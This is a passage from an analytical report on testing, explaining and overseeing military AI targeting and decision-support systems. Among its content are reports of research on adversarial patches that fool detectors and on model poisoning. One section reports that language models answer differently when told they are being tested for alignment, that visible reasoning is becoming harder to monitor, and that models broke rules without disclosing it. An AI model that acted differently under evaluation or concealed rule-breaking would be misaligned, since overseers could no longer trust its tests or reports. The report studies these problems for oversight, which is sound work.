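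Commanders could keep some of the benefit of opaque models by treating warnings differently from recommendations to attack. They could pause a strike solely because a model warns that civilians are present, but require other evidence before approving a strike on an object it labels "launcher". False warnings would then let some real launchers escape, so a commander would need to know how often the model raises them.

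## Whether testing can show that a system is robust

Testers can measure how often a model raises false warnings, but the rate they find applies to the conditions of the test. A commander needs to know whether it will hold in next month's weather, over another town, or against an enemy who has started to use decoys. Armed forces and standards bodies call this robustness, but they define it differently, and testers would have to do quite different work depending on which definition they used.

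### Two definitions

JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence directive, defines robustness as the ability to respond appropriately to inputs outside the intended design. The ministry accepts that nobody is likely to identify all such inputs, so a team has to define and demonstrate the right response only to those it can reasonably expect. *The UK's AI Principles* describes the aim as coping "without failing catastrophically".

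A team testing a launcher detector built for deserts might list snow, smoke and a cracked lens, decide how the system should respond to each, and then run it on examples. *Measuring Robustness*, another card in the British training tool, suggests responses such as switching to a safe mode or passing the problem to an operator. A detector could therefore pass the test without finding any launchers in snow if it marked every snow picture "unfamiliar conditions, ask an analyst".

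*Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025), by the European Defence Agency's TAID Working Group, sets a stricter standard. Citing ISO/IEC 22989, it defines robustness as maintaining the intended level of performance "under any circumstances". The desert detector fails this standard if it finds a smaller share of launchers in snow than in sand. Read literally, the definition also requires the detector to maintain its performance in fog so thick that the picture shows no launcher.

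No set of trials can establish such a claim, because some pictures remain untested even after a million successes. A single failure is enough to disprove it. ISO (2021) uses the same definition in ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, its overview of robustness methods, but concedes that testers are unlikely to vary the inputs enough to guarantee anything about performance.

The TAID Working Group gives little detail on how to measure robustness. It advises measuring delays, errors and deviations, introducing errors and simulating attacks. It is more specific in its entry on reliability, where it proposes checking performance on data like the training data, on slightly different data and on maliciously altered data. It also proposes checking whether the system recognises very unfamiliar data and gives accurate confidence scores. The group's separate annex on risk refers only to "a wide variety of conditions",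 which a tester could at least list.

The two definitions lead to more similar work in practice than their wording suggests. In ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, a December 2025 draft on statistical methods, ISO (2025) keeps the phrase "under any circumstances" but tells organisations to state the intended conditions, the disturbances they care about and the loss of performance they will accept. ISO also counts a handover to an operator as one way to achieve robustness. A European tester who follows the draft would therefore produce a list much like the British one.

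Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about the EU's AI Act, which exempts purely military systems. They argue that robustness is not a fixed property of a system and that the act does not specify clearly enough what robustness means or how to assess it. A contract that simply requires a "robust" detector has the same defect, because the supplier can choose the test conditions.

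### Four sources of trouble

A list of test conditions should separate four things that can go wrong, because testers have to reproduce each in a different way.

| Source of trouble | In the lorry case | How testers can reproduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Natural disturbance | Rain, blur or a dirty lens spoils the picture | Film in bad weather or add noise to good pictures |
| Changed conditions | The war moves to snow, a city or a steeper camera angle | Collect pictures from new places, seasons and angles |
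| Deliberate deception | The enemy uses paint, nets or decoys | Have specialists try to fool the detector |
| Stale or corrupted data | The depot record is eight years old, or someone has altered it | Plant false and outdated records and see what reaches the screen |

Testers can estimate how often rain causes a detector to make errors by sampling rainy days, because the weather does not adapt to the detector. But an enemy looks for the detector's weak points. If one paint scheme in 10,000 fools the detector, a tester who tries 300 schemes at random will probably miss it, while an enemy who discovers it can paint every launcher that way. The failure rate in random trials is then a poor estimate of the failure rate in war.

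*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of research on recognising targets in radar images, lists changes in the target, environmental effects and deliberate interference under robustness. This list covers what can happen to an image but not outdated records.

### What the ISO/IEC 24029 series measures

The most exact notion of robustness concerns small changes to one known input. A model f is locally robust at an input x if its output stays the same for every input within distance ε of x:

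f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

For the detector, x is a picture written as a list of pixel values, f(x) is its label, and x′ is an altered picture. The distance ‖x′ − x‖ can be defined as the largest change in any one pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and ε is 2, each pixel in x′ can usually take five values.

Even then, a picture has far too many versions to test them all, but engineers can sometimes prove a result that covers every one. For example, a toy model with two inputs might compute a score of 2x₁ − 3x₂ and output the label "launcher" when the score is above zero. At x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.3, the score is 0.7. If neither input changes by more than ε, the score can fall by at most 2ε + 3ε = 5ε, so the label cannot change while ε is below 0.14.

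A real network has many layers, and engineers usually have to approximate how far each layer's output can move. The approximation may become too loose to show whether the network is robust. ISO/IEC 24029-2, the part of the series on such formal methods, lists three possible outcomes: a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result (ISO, 2023). It also warns that the methods can be hard to scale up.

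Even a successful proof leaves out a good deal:

- It covers one picture and its close neighbours, and no other picture in the test set.
- It shows that the label is stable, not that it is right. A detector can call a crane lorry a launcher very stably.
- Snow changes a picture far more than a small ε allows.

ISO also describes global robustness, a guarantee over all possible inputs. Engineers can specify it where each input has a meaning, as in aircraft collision-avoidance software, because they know which values are possible. Specifying it is much harder for images, because a pixel has no meaning by itself.

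The draft on statistical methods measures larger changes. Testers run the same assessment in expected and unexpected conditions and subtract:

performance drop = performance in expected conditions − performance in unexpected conditions

The organisation sets the largest acceptable drop beforehand, and the system counts as robust if the measured drop is smaller. ISO does not set this limit for any use. Looking only at the drop can also mislead a buyer. A detector that finds 95 per cent of launchers in the desert and 80 per cent in snow has a drop of 15 points. One that finds 50 per cent in the desert and 48 per cent in snow has a drop of only 2 points, but it is worse in both places.

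ISO's draft measures resistance to attack by the share of inputs that a model gets wrong when an attacker may alter each one by up to a fixed amount. An enemy with a camouflage net could exceed that limit. ISO acknowledges that statistical methods "are not sound", meaning that they can find failures but cannot guarantee that there are none. ISO lists the document as a draft on which voting has closed, so its wording could still change.

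The series assesses neural networks, so it does not cover the database records or the ranking software in the decision pipeline.

### How much a clean run proves

Suppose that testers show the detector 300 pictures and it gets every one right. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

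(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Errors per 1,000 recommendations at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 |

After 300 trials without an error, the detector may be perfect, or it may make as many as 10 errors in every 1,000 recommendations. At the 1,000 recommendations an hour advertised for Maven, that would be up to 10 errors an hour. A single error in the 300 trials would raise the upper bound on the error rate from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. JSP 936 requires teams to demonstrate performance with a confidence that matches the risk. For software that recommends targets, that could mean thousands of trials.

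The trials also have to be independent, and pictures often are not. One European military data set has 3,316 frames from 80 videos. If a detector handled every frame correctly, a tester who counted frames would report a bound of 3 ÷ 3,316, or 0.09 per cent. But when frames come from the same video or drone flight, a detector may succeed or fail on them together. Counting videos gives a bound of 3 ÷ 80, or nearly 4 per cent.

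Most importantly, the trials have to match the conditions of use. Suppose that all 300 pictures show desert and that 30 per cent of the fighting will take place in snow. The trials put an upper bound of 1 per cent on the failure rate in desert but no bound on the failure rate in snow. The bound for the whole campaign is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 100, or about 31 per cent.

Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes impractical. Ten conditions such as light, rain and camera angle, each at three levels, make 59,049 combinations, and testing each one 300 times would take almost 18 million trials. Testers therefore have to assume that performance in some combinations predicts performance in others, an assumption that often fails for learned models.

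The bound also applies only to the version tested. A team would have to run 100 trials a day to complete 3,000 on each new model within the Pentagon's 30-day target.

### When most objects are civilian

A detector can keep exactly the same error rates in a new place and still become much less useful. Suppose that it searches 10,000 structures, of which 100 are military. It detects 95 per cent of the military ones and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the others:

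true reports = 0.95 × 100 = 95

false reports = 0.01 × 9,900 = 99

More than half of the 194 reports are wrong, although both error rates seem good. That share depends on how many military structures there are.

| Military structures among 10,000 | True reports | False reports | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 50 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 90 | 91% |
| 100 | 95 | 99 | 49% |
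| 10 | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |

The top row resembles a test set with equal numbers of military and civilian structures, which is convenient because it gives testers plenty of both. A supplier could honestly report 99 per cent precision on such a set, yet about half the reports an officer saw in an ordinary city would be false. ISO's draft treats a change in the mix of inputs as a robustness concern even if no single input looks unusual.

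If 100 of the 10,000 structures are military, the false-alarm rate has to be about 0.05 per cent for 95 per cent of reports to be right. To support that figure, testers would need to run the system on nearly 6,000 civilian structures without a false alarm, and those structures would have to resemble the ones in the area of operations.

### What recent experiments found

In recent experiments, accuracy fell most when conditions changed. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained an image model to tell 40 types of civilian vehicle apart in radar pictures from two simple settings, sandstone and bare soil. The model was right on 96.8 per cent of other pictures from the same settings, but on only 22.8 per cent of pictures from a factory, a city and woodland. Random guessing would be right 2.5 per cent of the time.

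Shaya then trained models on parts of each picture to find the cause. A model trained only on the background, with the vehicle blanked out, scored 75.6 per cent in the familiar settings and 6.9 per cent in the new ones. A model trained only on the vehicle scored 30.8 per cent in the new settings, higher than one trained on the whole picture. Much of the original score had therefore come from recognising the ground around the vehicles, as when a launcher detector learns to detect concrete.

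Vehicle type can't explain all of this, because a standard set of ten military vehicles showed the same weakness. A model trained on those pictures still identified 73.3 per cent of the vehicles when the centre of each picture, where the vehicle was, had been blanked out. A second model, pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, identified 79.2 per cent from the background alone. Both models scored 99.1 per cent on complete pictures, so a buyer who compared only those scores would see no difference between them.

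Accuracy also fell as the radar's downward viewing angle moved further from those in the training data. With the amount of training data held constant, accuracy averaged 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees. Models trained at a single angle scored between 83 and 89 per cent at that angle. Covering more angles with the same number of images did not help, so an army may need more data for each angle it expects to use.

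Telling 40 vehicle types apart is harder than telling a launcher from a lorry, so these figures do not predict how well a fielded detector would perform. But they support JSP 936's advice to collect test data separately from training data, and also the people who put testing first, since a better test exposed the fault.

Military footage has been just as hard for detectors trained on civilian images. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of public detectors on the 80 videos mentioned above, filmed in France and Norway. The consortium that made the videos had not released them, so no developer could have trained on them. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles, not to tell a tank from a car.

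The score, average precision, combines missed objects and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 100. A detection counts only if its box overlaps the true one closely enough. The best detector scored 29.3. No detector exceeded 10 on small objects seen from the air, using a stricter version of the score. Further training on civilian drone pictures raised one model's score from 17.5 to 27.1 on aerial views but lowered it from 26.9 to 18.9 on ground views.

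Some of the low scores result from the scoring rule. A few boxes overlapped the true box too little because they left out a tank's gun barrel, an omission that would hardly matter to an officer. All the aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage from Norway, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of viewpoint from that of place. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that developers still need military training data, which Maven's developers have had. The scores therefore measure the "military delta" for civilian models and provide little evidence about Maven itself.

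Deliberate deception can defeat a detector that works in bad weather. *ARMOR* (2026) tests aerial detectors against adversarial patches, which are patterns designed to hide an object from a model. In simulated bad weather, the patches cut an undefended detector's confidence from 0.47 to 0.23. They cut confidence from 0.65 to about 0.35 for a detector with extra training, and from 0.90 to between 0.71 and 0.73 for one with the new defence. The usual threshold for reporting an object is 0.50, so only the detector with the new defence would typically still report the object.

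However, an attack designed with the defence in mind reduced its confidence to 0.48, just below the threshold. A successful trial against known attacks therefore gives only limited assurance about new ones. The TAID Working Group likewise finds that no single defence works against every kind of attack, and adds that defences can reduce a model's ordinary performance.

Language models have different weak points. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945 and scored their tactical decisions from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the nine, scored 0.94 in open country and 0.80 in cities. DeepSeek-V3.2's score fell from 0.85 to 0.64.

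Li and colleagues imitated poor intelligence by removing between 20 and 80 per cent of the information, or by replacing the same shares with conflicting reports from seemingly credible sources. They report a catastrophic loss of performance when information was missing. Compressing small models to run on portable computers also harmed performance. One model's rate of compliance with the law of war fell from 31 to 7.5 per cent, so a test of the uncompressed model would not have shown how the version that troops carried performed.

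The scores come from three language models that applied checklists written by military lawyers, and all three were among the nine models tested. That makes the exact figures less dependable, and companies have since released newer models. The scenarios also don't fully reproduce the depot problem, because a model can detect a conflict between two reports, but an old record may agree with everything else on the screen.

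A language model may even respond differently because it is in a test. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to play a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Each model rated 32 scenarios, ten times with an opening sentence saying that it was being tested for alignment with human values and ten times without it. Across all 12,800 answers, the average rating was 20.7 without the sentence and 7.3 with it, and adding the sentence lowered the average for every model.

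The sentence also changed what the answers depended on. The probability of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12 when it was included. Chupilkin does not conclude that the models were deceiving anyone, and the scenarios were much simpler than staff work. But the result means that the wording of a trial can change the behaviour being tested. A headquarters should run trials with the same instructions and screens that staff will use, and compare them with trials that openly mention testing.

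### What monitoring can add

Monitoring lets staff check the assumption that trials match use. In its draft, ISO tells organisations to keep collecting data from operation and testing the model against the original thresholds, and to do so more often where the risk is higher. If the detector had a 1 per cent error limit in trials and staff find 5 errors in 100 randomly chosen recommendations, they have good reason to stop relying on the trial result.

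Such checks take time to reveal a problem. If the error rate has risen to 5 per cent, staff need to check about 60 recommendations to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error. At 1,000 recommendations an hour, the detector would make about 50 errors in that hour, and some strikes might already have happened. The Asser Institute's *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* warns that many problems with military AI will become apparent only after failures have harmed people.

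Software can raise some warnings sooner by comparing new inputs with the training data, which the TAID Working Group recommends for systems in use. If a detector's training data included no snow, for example, the software could warn the officer about a snowy image before anyone knew whether the detector's label was right. *Multiple Distribution Shift -- Aerial (MDS-A)* (2025) provides simulated aerial images in six kinds of weather for developing such methods, along with results for rules meant to catch a detector's errors as it runs.

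These warnings depend on the picture looking unusual, but a well-made decoy may look normal, and so will a warehouse with an outdated record. For the depot entry, showing the record's date would help more than any analysis of the image. Staff also have to check some pictures in which the detector found nothing, because a missed launcher produces no recommendation to review.

The dispute over testing is partly about whether trial results predict errors in the field, and armed forces could measure that directly. Before each deployment, testers would publish, at least within the government, the conditions they covered and a 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate. A separate team would then establish the truth about a random sample of cases from operations, including recommendations that officers rejected and objects the software ignored.

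If 20 deployments in different seasons and places were compared in this way, at most about one should exceed its bound by chance. A result close to that, with enemies trying to deceive the software, would be strong evidence that trials can support trust. If eight exceeded their bounds, commanders would have good reason to treat test results as valid only for the exact conditions tested. The detector's average score would not settle this, because testers can correctly predict the error rate of even a mediocre system.

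## Whether explanations help operators judge a recommendation

An officer who knows that about 10 recommendations in 100 are wrong still has to work out which ones. Official policies call for explanations partly for this reason. An explanation can help only if wrong recommendations come with weaker or odder reasons than right ones, and if the officer notices the difference in the time available.

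### Four kinds of explanation

Suppose the detector has labelled the lorry "launcher, 0.91". The screen could support that label in four ways.

| Explanation | How software makes it | Must it reflect what the model computed? |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted parts of the picture | It alters the picture and records how the score changes | No, it is usually an approximation |
| Similar past cases | It finds stored pictures that the model represents in a similar way | Only partly |
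| Stated confidence | It converts the model's final scores into a number between 0 and 1 | Yes, but the number may not match how often the model is right |
| Written reasons | A language model generates them | No |

Highlighting usually takes the form of a saliency map, which colours the pixels that seem to affect the score most. Two related methods, LIME and SHAP, feed altered copies of an input to the model and compare the outputs. LIME fits a simple formula that imitates the model near one picture. SHAP divides the score among the features. In an invented case, the detector's score is 0.10 when software blanks out both the lorry's roof and the concrete beneath it, 0.30 with only the roof visible, 0.50 with only the concrete, and 0.91 with both. Revealing the roof adds 0.20 if the concrete is hidden and 0.41 if it is visible. SHAP takes the average, and does the same for the concrete:

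roof = (0.20 + 0.41) ÷ 2 = 0.305

concrete = (0.40 + 0.61) ÷ 2 = 0.505

An officer who learned that the concrete counted for more than the roof would have good reason to doubt the label. But the figures depend on what the software puts in the blanked-out areas. Grey squares and patches of grass could give different results, and the training data may not have included pictures like either. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, point out that many such methods observe a model only from outside, so an explanation may reflect correlations in the data or quirks of the method. Engineers also can't check an explanation against the true one, because nobody knows what that is.

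Schuster and Boge propose two consistency checks. A single explanation method should give consistent explanations of closely related cases, and different methods should agree. If SHAP attributes the model's output to the roof in one frame of drone video and to the concrete in an almost identical frame, engineers should stop relying on it there. Passing both checks is good evidence that the explanations are correct, but not proof, since several methods can agree and all be wrong.

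Software finds similar cases by comparing the internal numbers that the model computes for each picture before producing a label. It searches the training pictures for the closest match and might show the officer three launchers, all standing in sand. An officer looking at a lorry in snow would immediately see how these examples differ from it. However, the model did not look up those three pictures when it labelled the lorry, and they may resemble it in ways that hardly affected the label.

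Rutgers University and GE Healthcare tried explanation by example on scans of collapsed lungs, a common battlefield injury. Their software picked the examples that would best teach a radiologist why the model had reached its answer. Turek reports in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a presentation from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, that radiologists could then predict the model's answer better than they could predict the condition itself. That is useful for learning how a model behaves, but to catch a mistake, the radiologist also needs an independent idea of what is wrong with the patient.

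A confidence score comes straight from the model's own computation. With only two possible labels, a common formula is:

confidence in "launcher" = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(L − C))

Here L and C are the model's final scores for "launcher" and "crane lorry". A difference of 2.3 gives a confidence of 0.91. If training had made both scores twice as large, the difference would be 4.6 and the confidence 0.99, but every label would stay the same. Testers can correct for this by collecting many labels with confidence near 0.9, counting how many are right and rescaling the scores so that the confidence matches that proportion. The correction holds only for conditions like those in the test.

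Written reasons are the easiest kind of explanation to read, but the hardest to check. When a language model is asked why it ranked a target first, it generates the answer as it would any other text, and nothing ensures that the reasons match the computation behind the ranking. Many newer models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This can be more informative than reasons given afterwards, because the model uses the words it has already written to compute the next ones, but much of the computation may still not appear in the text.

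Researchers expect models' visible reasoning to become a less dependable guide. In December, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor frontier models are weakening. The technical report behind that finding, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than its researchers had anticipated. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki (2026) describes how a team at OpenAI measured how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how far they can control what their reasoning shows. Both measures are imperfect proxies, but the team expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through what they write. In separate tests of cheating, AISI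 found that models often broke the rules without mentioning it in their reasoning, and did not reliably admit it when asked.

These tests mostly involve agents that carry out tasks, not models that advise a headquarters. But an officer has no better way than a tester to tell whether a model's written explanation gives its real reason.

All four kinds of explanation also omit the options that the software has filtered out. War on the Rocks (2026), an American online magazine on defence, uses the term "triage trap" for workflows in which software decides which options reach a commander. In such a workflow, a commander could receive an excellent explanation of the first target on the list without learning that the software had removed a better option.

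### More right decisions, and more wrong advice acted on

Explanations can improve an operator's overall record and still do harm. In the following invented example, 90 of 100 recommendations are right, and the figures for decisions with explanations are averages over many such batches of 100.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 72 of 90 | 85.5 of 90 |
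| Wrong recommendations accepted | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Correct decisions | 72 + 6 = 78 | 85.5 + 3 = 88.5 |

A supplier could fairly advertise that correct decisions rise from 78 to 88.5, but the number of wrong recommendations that the operator acts on nearly doubles. An operator who accepted every recommendation without reading it would make even more correct decisions, 90, but would act on all ten wrong recommendations.

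Whether the explanations are worth having depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If rejecting a right recommendation does 1 unit of harm and acting on a wrong one does k units, the total harm is 18 + 4k without explanations and 4.5 + 7k with them. The explanations therefore reduce the total only when k is below 4.5. In a supply office, an unnecessary delivery may do about as much harm as a missed one, so the explanations help. If the recommendation is to bomb a lorry, most commanders would put k far above 4.5, in which case the explanations increase the total harm.

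The example also shows why the operator's record improved. Psychologists separate a person's ability to tell two kinds of case apart from a general readiness to say yes. A standard measure of the ability is:

d′ = z(share of right ones accepted) − z(share of wrong ones accepted)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, with 50 per cent at zero. The value of d′ is about 1.1 both without explanations (0.84 − (−0.25)) and with them (1.64 − 0.52). The explanations have made the operator readier to accept all recommendations, as an order to trust the software more could have done, but no better at spotting bad ones.

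An experiment on explanations has to include wrong recommendations on purpose and report separately how often people accept the right ones and the wrong ones. Asking users whether they like the explanations, or trust the system more because of them, would not show whether the explanations help them tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

### What the experiments found

DARPA ran the largest early effort, a four-year programme on explainable AI that began in 2017. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes a plan to measure whether explanations improved users' understanding, trust and task performance. Researchers guided 1,900 of the roughly 12,700 participants through the experiments, and the rest worked unsupervised, many presumably online.

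People preferred systems that explained their decisions, but Turek reports that explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help, and that the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong and were especially valuable in unusual cases. The result for unusual cases is the most encouraging for a headquarters, because those are the cases an officer needs to catch. However, Turek's summary doesn't give the sizes of these effects, and most participants were not soldiers under time pressure.

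Some of the programme's clearest benefits were for engineers. A person using an explanation tool was better than the automated systems of 2020 at finding models that someone had poisoned during training. Another technique compared the evidence behind a label with the evidence the model had learned from, and used any mismatch to correct the label. It raised accuracy on a set of aircraft pictures from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent, and operators didn't have to read anything.

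In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied reliance in a military setting by surveying 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most of these rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The adviser was described as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still being in testing. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right.

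People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. The estimated chance of switching answers after advice from the algorithm was 19 per cent for those least familiar with AI, 29 per cent for those with middling familiarity and 22 per cent for the most familiar. Some switches were to the right answer, so these figures measure reliance more than error. They suggest that a one-day introductory course could leave officers more inclined to follow the software than no course would.

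In May 2025 researchers repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compare the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier rounds with advice from the algorithm, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials (20 of 516) and the public in 9.0 per cent (143 of 1,592). About half of these trials involved right advice. For trials with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, skill and attitudes to AI.

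Military education may explain part of the gap, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the experiment cannot isolate its effect. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, barely more than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. A gap remains after statistical adjustment for practice scores, though five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The public also took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

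Both groups apparently rejected correct advice in about 44 to 45 per cent of trials, but this figure probably exaggerates how much good advice they wasted. The 236 cadets completed 1,180 easier trials, and the algorithm advised on about 44 per cent of them, or roughly 520. The total of 516 therefore seems to include trials in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet. Because the researchers defined following advice as switching answers, a cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer.

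The cadets paid attention to the adviser's record. They switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was not, whereas the public hardly distinguished between the two (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). In the experiment these descriptions were unrelated to whether the advice was right, so heeding them could not make the cadets more accurate, though it is sensible to heed such descriptions when they are true.

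Judging a fielded system's advice would be harder for at least two reasons. The advice would be right far more than half the time, and earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people miss more errors when automation is consistently accurate. Participants also committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer using targeting software typically sees the yellow box first and may never form a separate opinion.

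Neither experiment gave participants any reasons for the advice. Kahn and colleagues describe theirs as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and there do not seem to be comparable public trials of explanations with serving officers or analysts. The best available guide is a 2025 research review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite. It found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs push people to question an output and verify it independently. A headquarters could apply this approach with little effort by hiding the detector's label until the officer has recorded a first judgement.

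### Patriot and Aegis

Two American air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, show how much training and doctrine can matter. Both track and identify aircraft and missiles, and guide missiles against them. Each can leave the firing decision to a person or fire automatically under human supervision. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compare the two in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* because the technology is very similar but the services use it very differently.

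Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, since an incoming ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics said that crews learned through rote drills instead of practising judgement, and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War gave crews further reason to trust it. In Iraq in 2003, the system misidentified the two allied aircraft whose crews died in friendly-fire incidents. In some of that year's incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a soldier confirmed the mistaken engagement. That approval was a formality if training had not prepared the soldier to refuse.

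The conditions made errors likely too. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites an official review's count of nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days of the war. With more than 4,000 flights for every missile attack, false alarms could easily outnumber real threats.

The Navy leans towards human judgement. Several qualified sailors help to identify each radar contact, and a 1991 training manual warns them that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft may be faulty. Yet in 1988 the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with the Aegis combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. The crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a descending military aircraft, although Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian one.

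Telling operators to be more sceptical would not have prevented both errors, because Patriot's crews trusted a wrong output and the Vincennes crew disregarded a correct one. The comparison is limited evidence about training, since the Navy manual dates from three years after the Vincennes disaster and is not evidence of what that crew had learned. A few incidents under very different conditions are also not enough to isolate the effect of doctrine.

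*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, adds that Patriot and Aegis run on explicit if-then rules, so engineers could trace the systems' errors afterwards. This makes the two cases more troubling for people who expect much from explanations, because even fully explicit logic did not help the crews in the minutes they had.

### Handlers and working animals

If explanations are unreliable and operators have little time to read them, trust might rest on experience with the system instead. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) proposes that people treat opaque military systems as handlers treat working dogs. A handler cannot see into a dog's mind but learns from long experience with it what it does well and when it is about to misbehave. Wood notes that owners often trust their dogs more than an animal psychologist would, though the psychologist knows more about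 why dogs act as they do.

Under the proposal, future handlers would be present while engineers train the model. They would learn what data it uses, watch its mistakes and see how retraining fixes them. They would also try to trick or break it. In the field, they would decide whether conditions suited the system, call off its use if the risk to civilians was too high, and answer for the result. Afterwards, they would help technicians find the causes of failures and have a say in retraining.

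Wood thinks explanations can help a handler who already knows the system well, but they may also create a false sense of security and weaken sound intuition. For the launcher detector, such a handler would be an officer who had spent weeks trying to fool it with crane lorries, snow and awnings. That officer might distrust a label before seeing an explanation.

Wood describes several differences between machines and dogs. A faulty model can repeat the same mistake on every networked platform that runs it, whereas a frightened dog's mistake is limited to one place. Soldiers may also grow too attached to robots. Wood cites a soldier who ran about 50 metres under machine-gun fire to rescue a bomb-disposal robot, which defeats the purpose of using a robot to keep soldiers out of danger.

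Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, prefer a model based on how officers lead people. Under mission command, a commander sets the aim, the limits and the acceptable risk, and trusts subordinates to work out the rest. They concede that several of its principles apply to machines only in some contexts. Their model is mainly for robots that act on orders, and it is less useful to an officer who has to judge a single label.

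The main objection to the handler proposal is that experience teaches people when to trust a system only if they find out when they were wrong. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe drivers who learned to use driver-assistance systems by driving and came to misunderstand or misuse them after a few trips. Because his trips had gone well, the then president of Tesla grew so comfortable while testing the company's Autopilot in 2016 that he stopped paying attention and missed motorway exits while busy with emails and calls.

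A military handler would often get even less feedback. Suppose a detector gets 2% of its recommendations wrong, and an officer reads 20 a day but later learns whether the recommendation was right for only five of them. On average, the officer would discover one error every ten days, or three a month. A new model under the Pentagon's 30-day policy would then make much of that experience out of date. Suppliers of commercial language models are also unlikely to let officers observe training.

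Wood answers that handlers need structured experience from the training phase onwards, not just time with a finished product. This meets the objection for a detector that the armed forces train themselves and rarely change. Armies also test explosives-detection dogs rather than relying only on a handler's feel for the animal. For decision-support systems, CSET similarly recommends formal examinations for operators involved in lethal operations and regular recertification of their units. Examiners could mix wrong recommendations with sound ones, as in operator trials, and repeat the exam whenever the model changes.

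## Whether human approval keeps someone accountable

An officer who passes such an exam may still have to answer for a strike that went wrong because of somebody else's mistake. Human approval only identifies someone to answer for the result, though armed forces often present it as the guarantee of accountability on the grounds that the software only recommends and a person decides. If the officer in the lorry example had no way to discover that the depot record was eight years old, punishing them would not correct the record or prevent the next mistake.

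### Britain's named officers and America's chain of command

Britain's Ministry of Defence spreads responsibility over the whole life of a system. In JSP 936, it holds that only people can be responsible for the lawful and ethical use of AI, and that the operator and the duty holder do not carry that responsibility alone. Those who govern a project must name a person responsible for each thing that contributes to the outcome, such as the correctness of the training data. For every agreed use, they must also state where people exercise control and who is ultimately accountable, and check this again if the use changes. A team that divides work between people and software must show that people still control the system's effects and answer for them, so that there is no "accountability gap".

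The level of ethical risk determines who approves a project. Minor and moderate risks stay within the service or organisation concerned, while major ones go to a body that oversees all of defence, such as a joint committee. Severe and critical risks go to the second permanent under-secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. The executive board of each main part of the ministry must send the under-secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance, with evidence that auditors can check.

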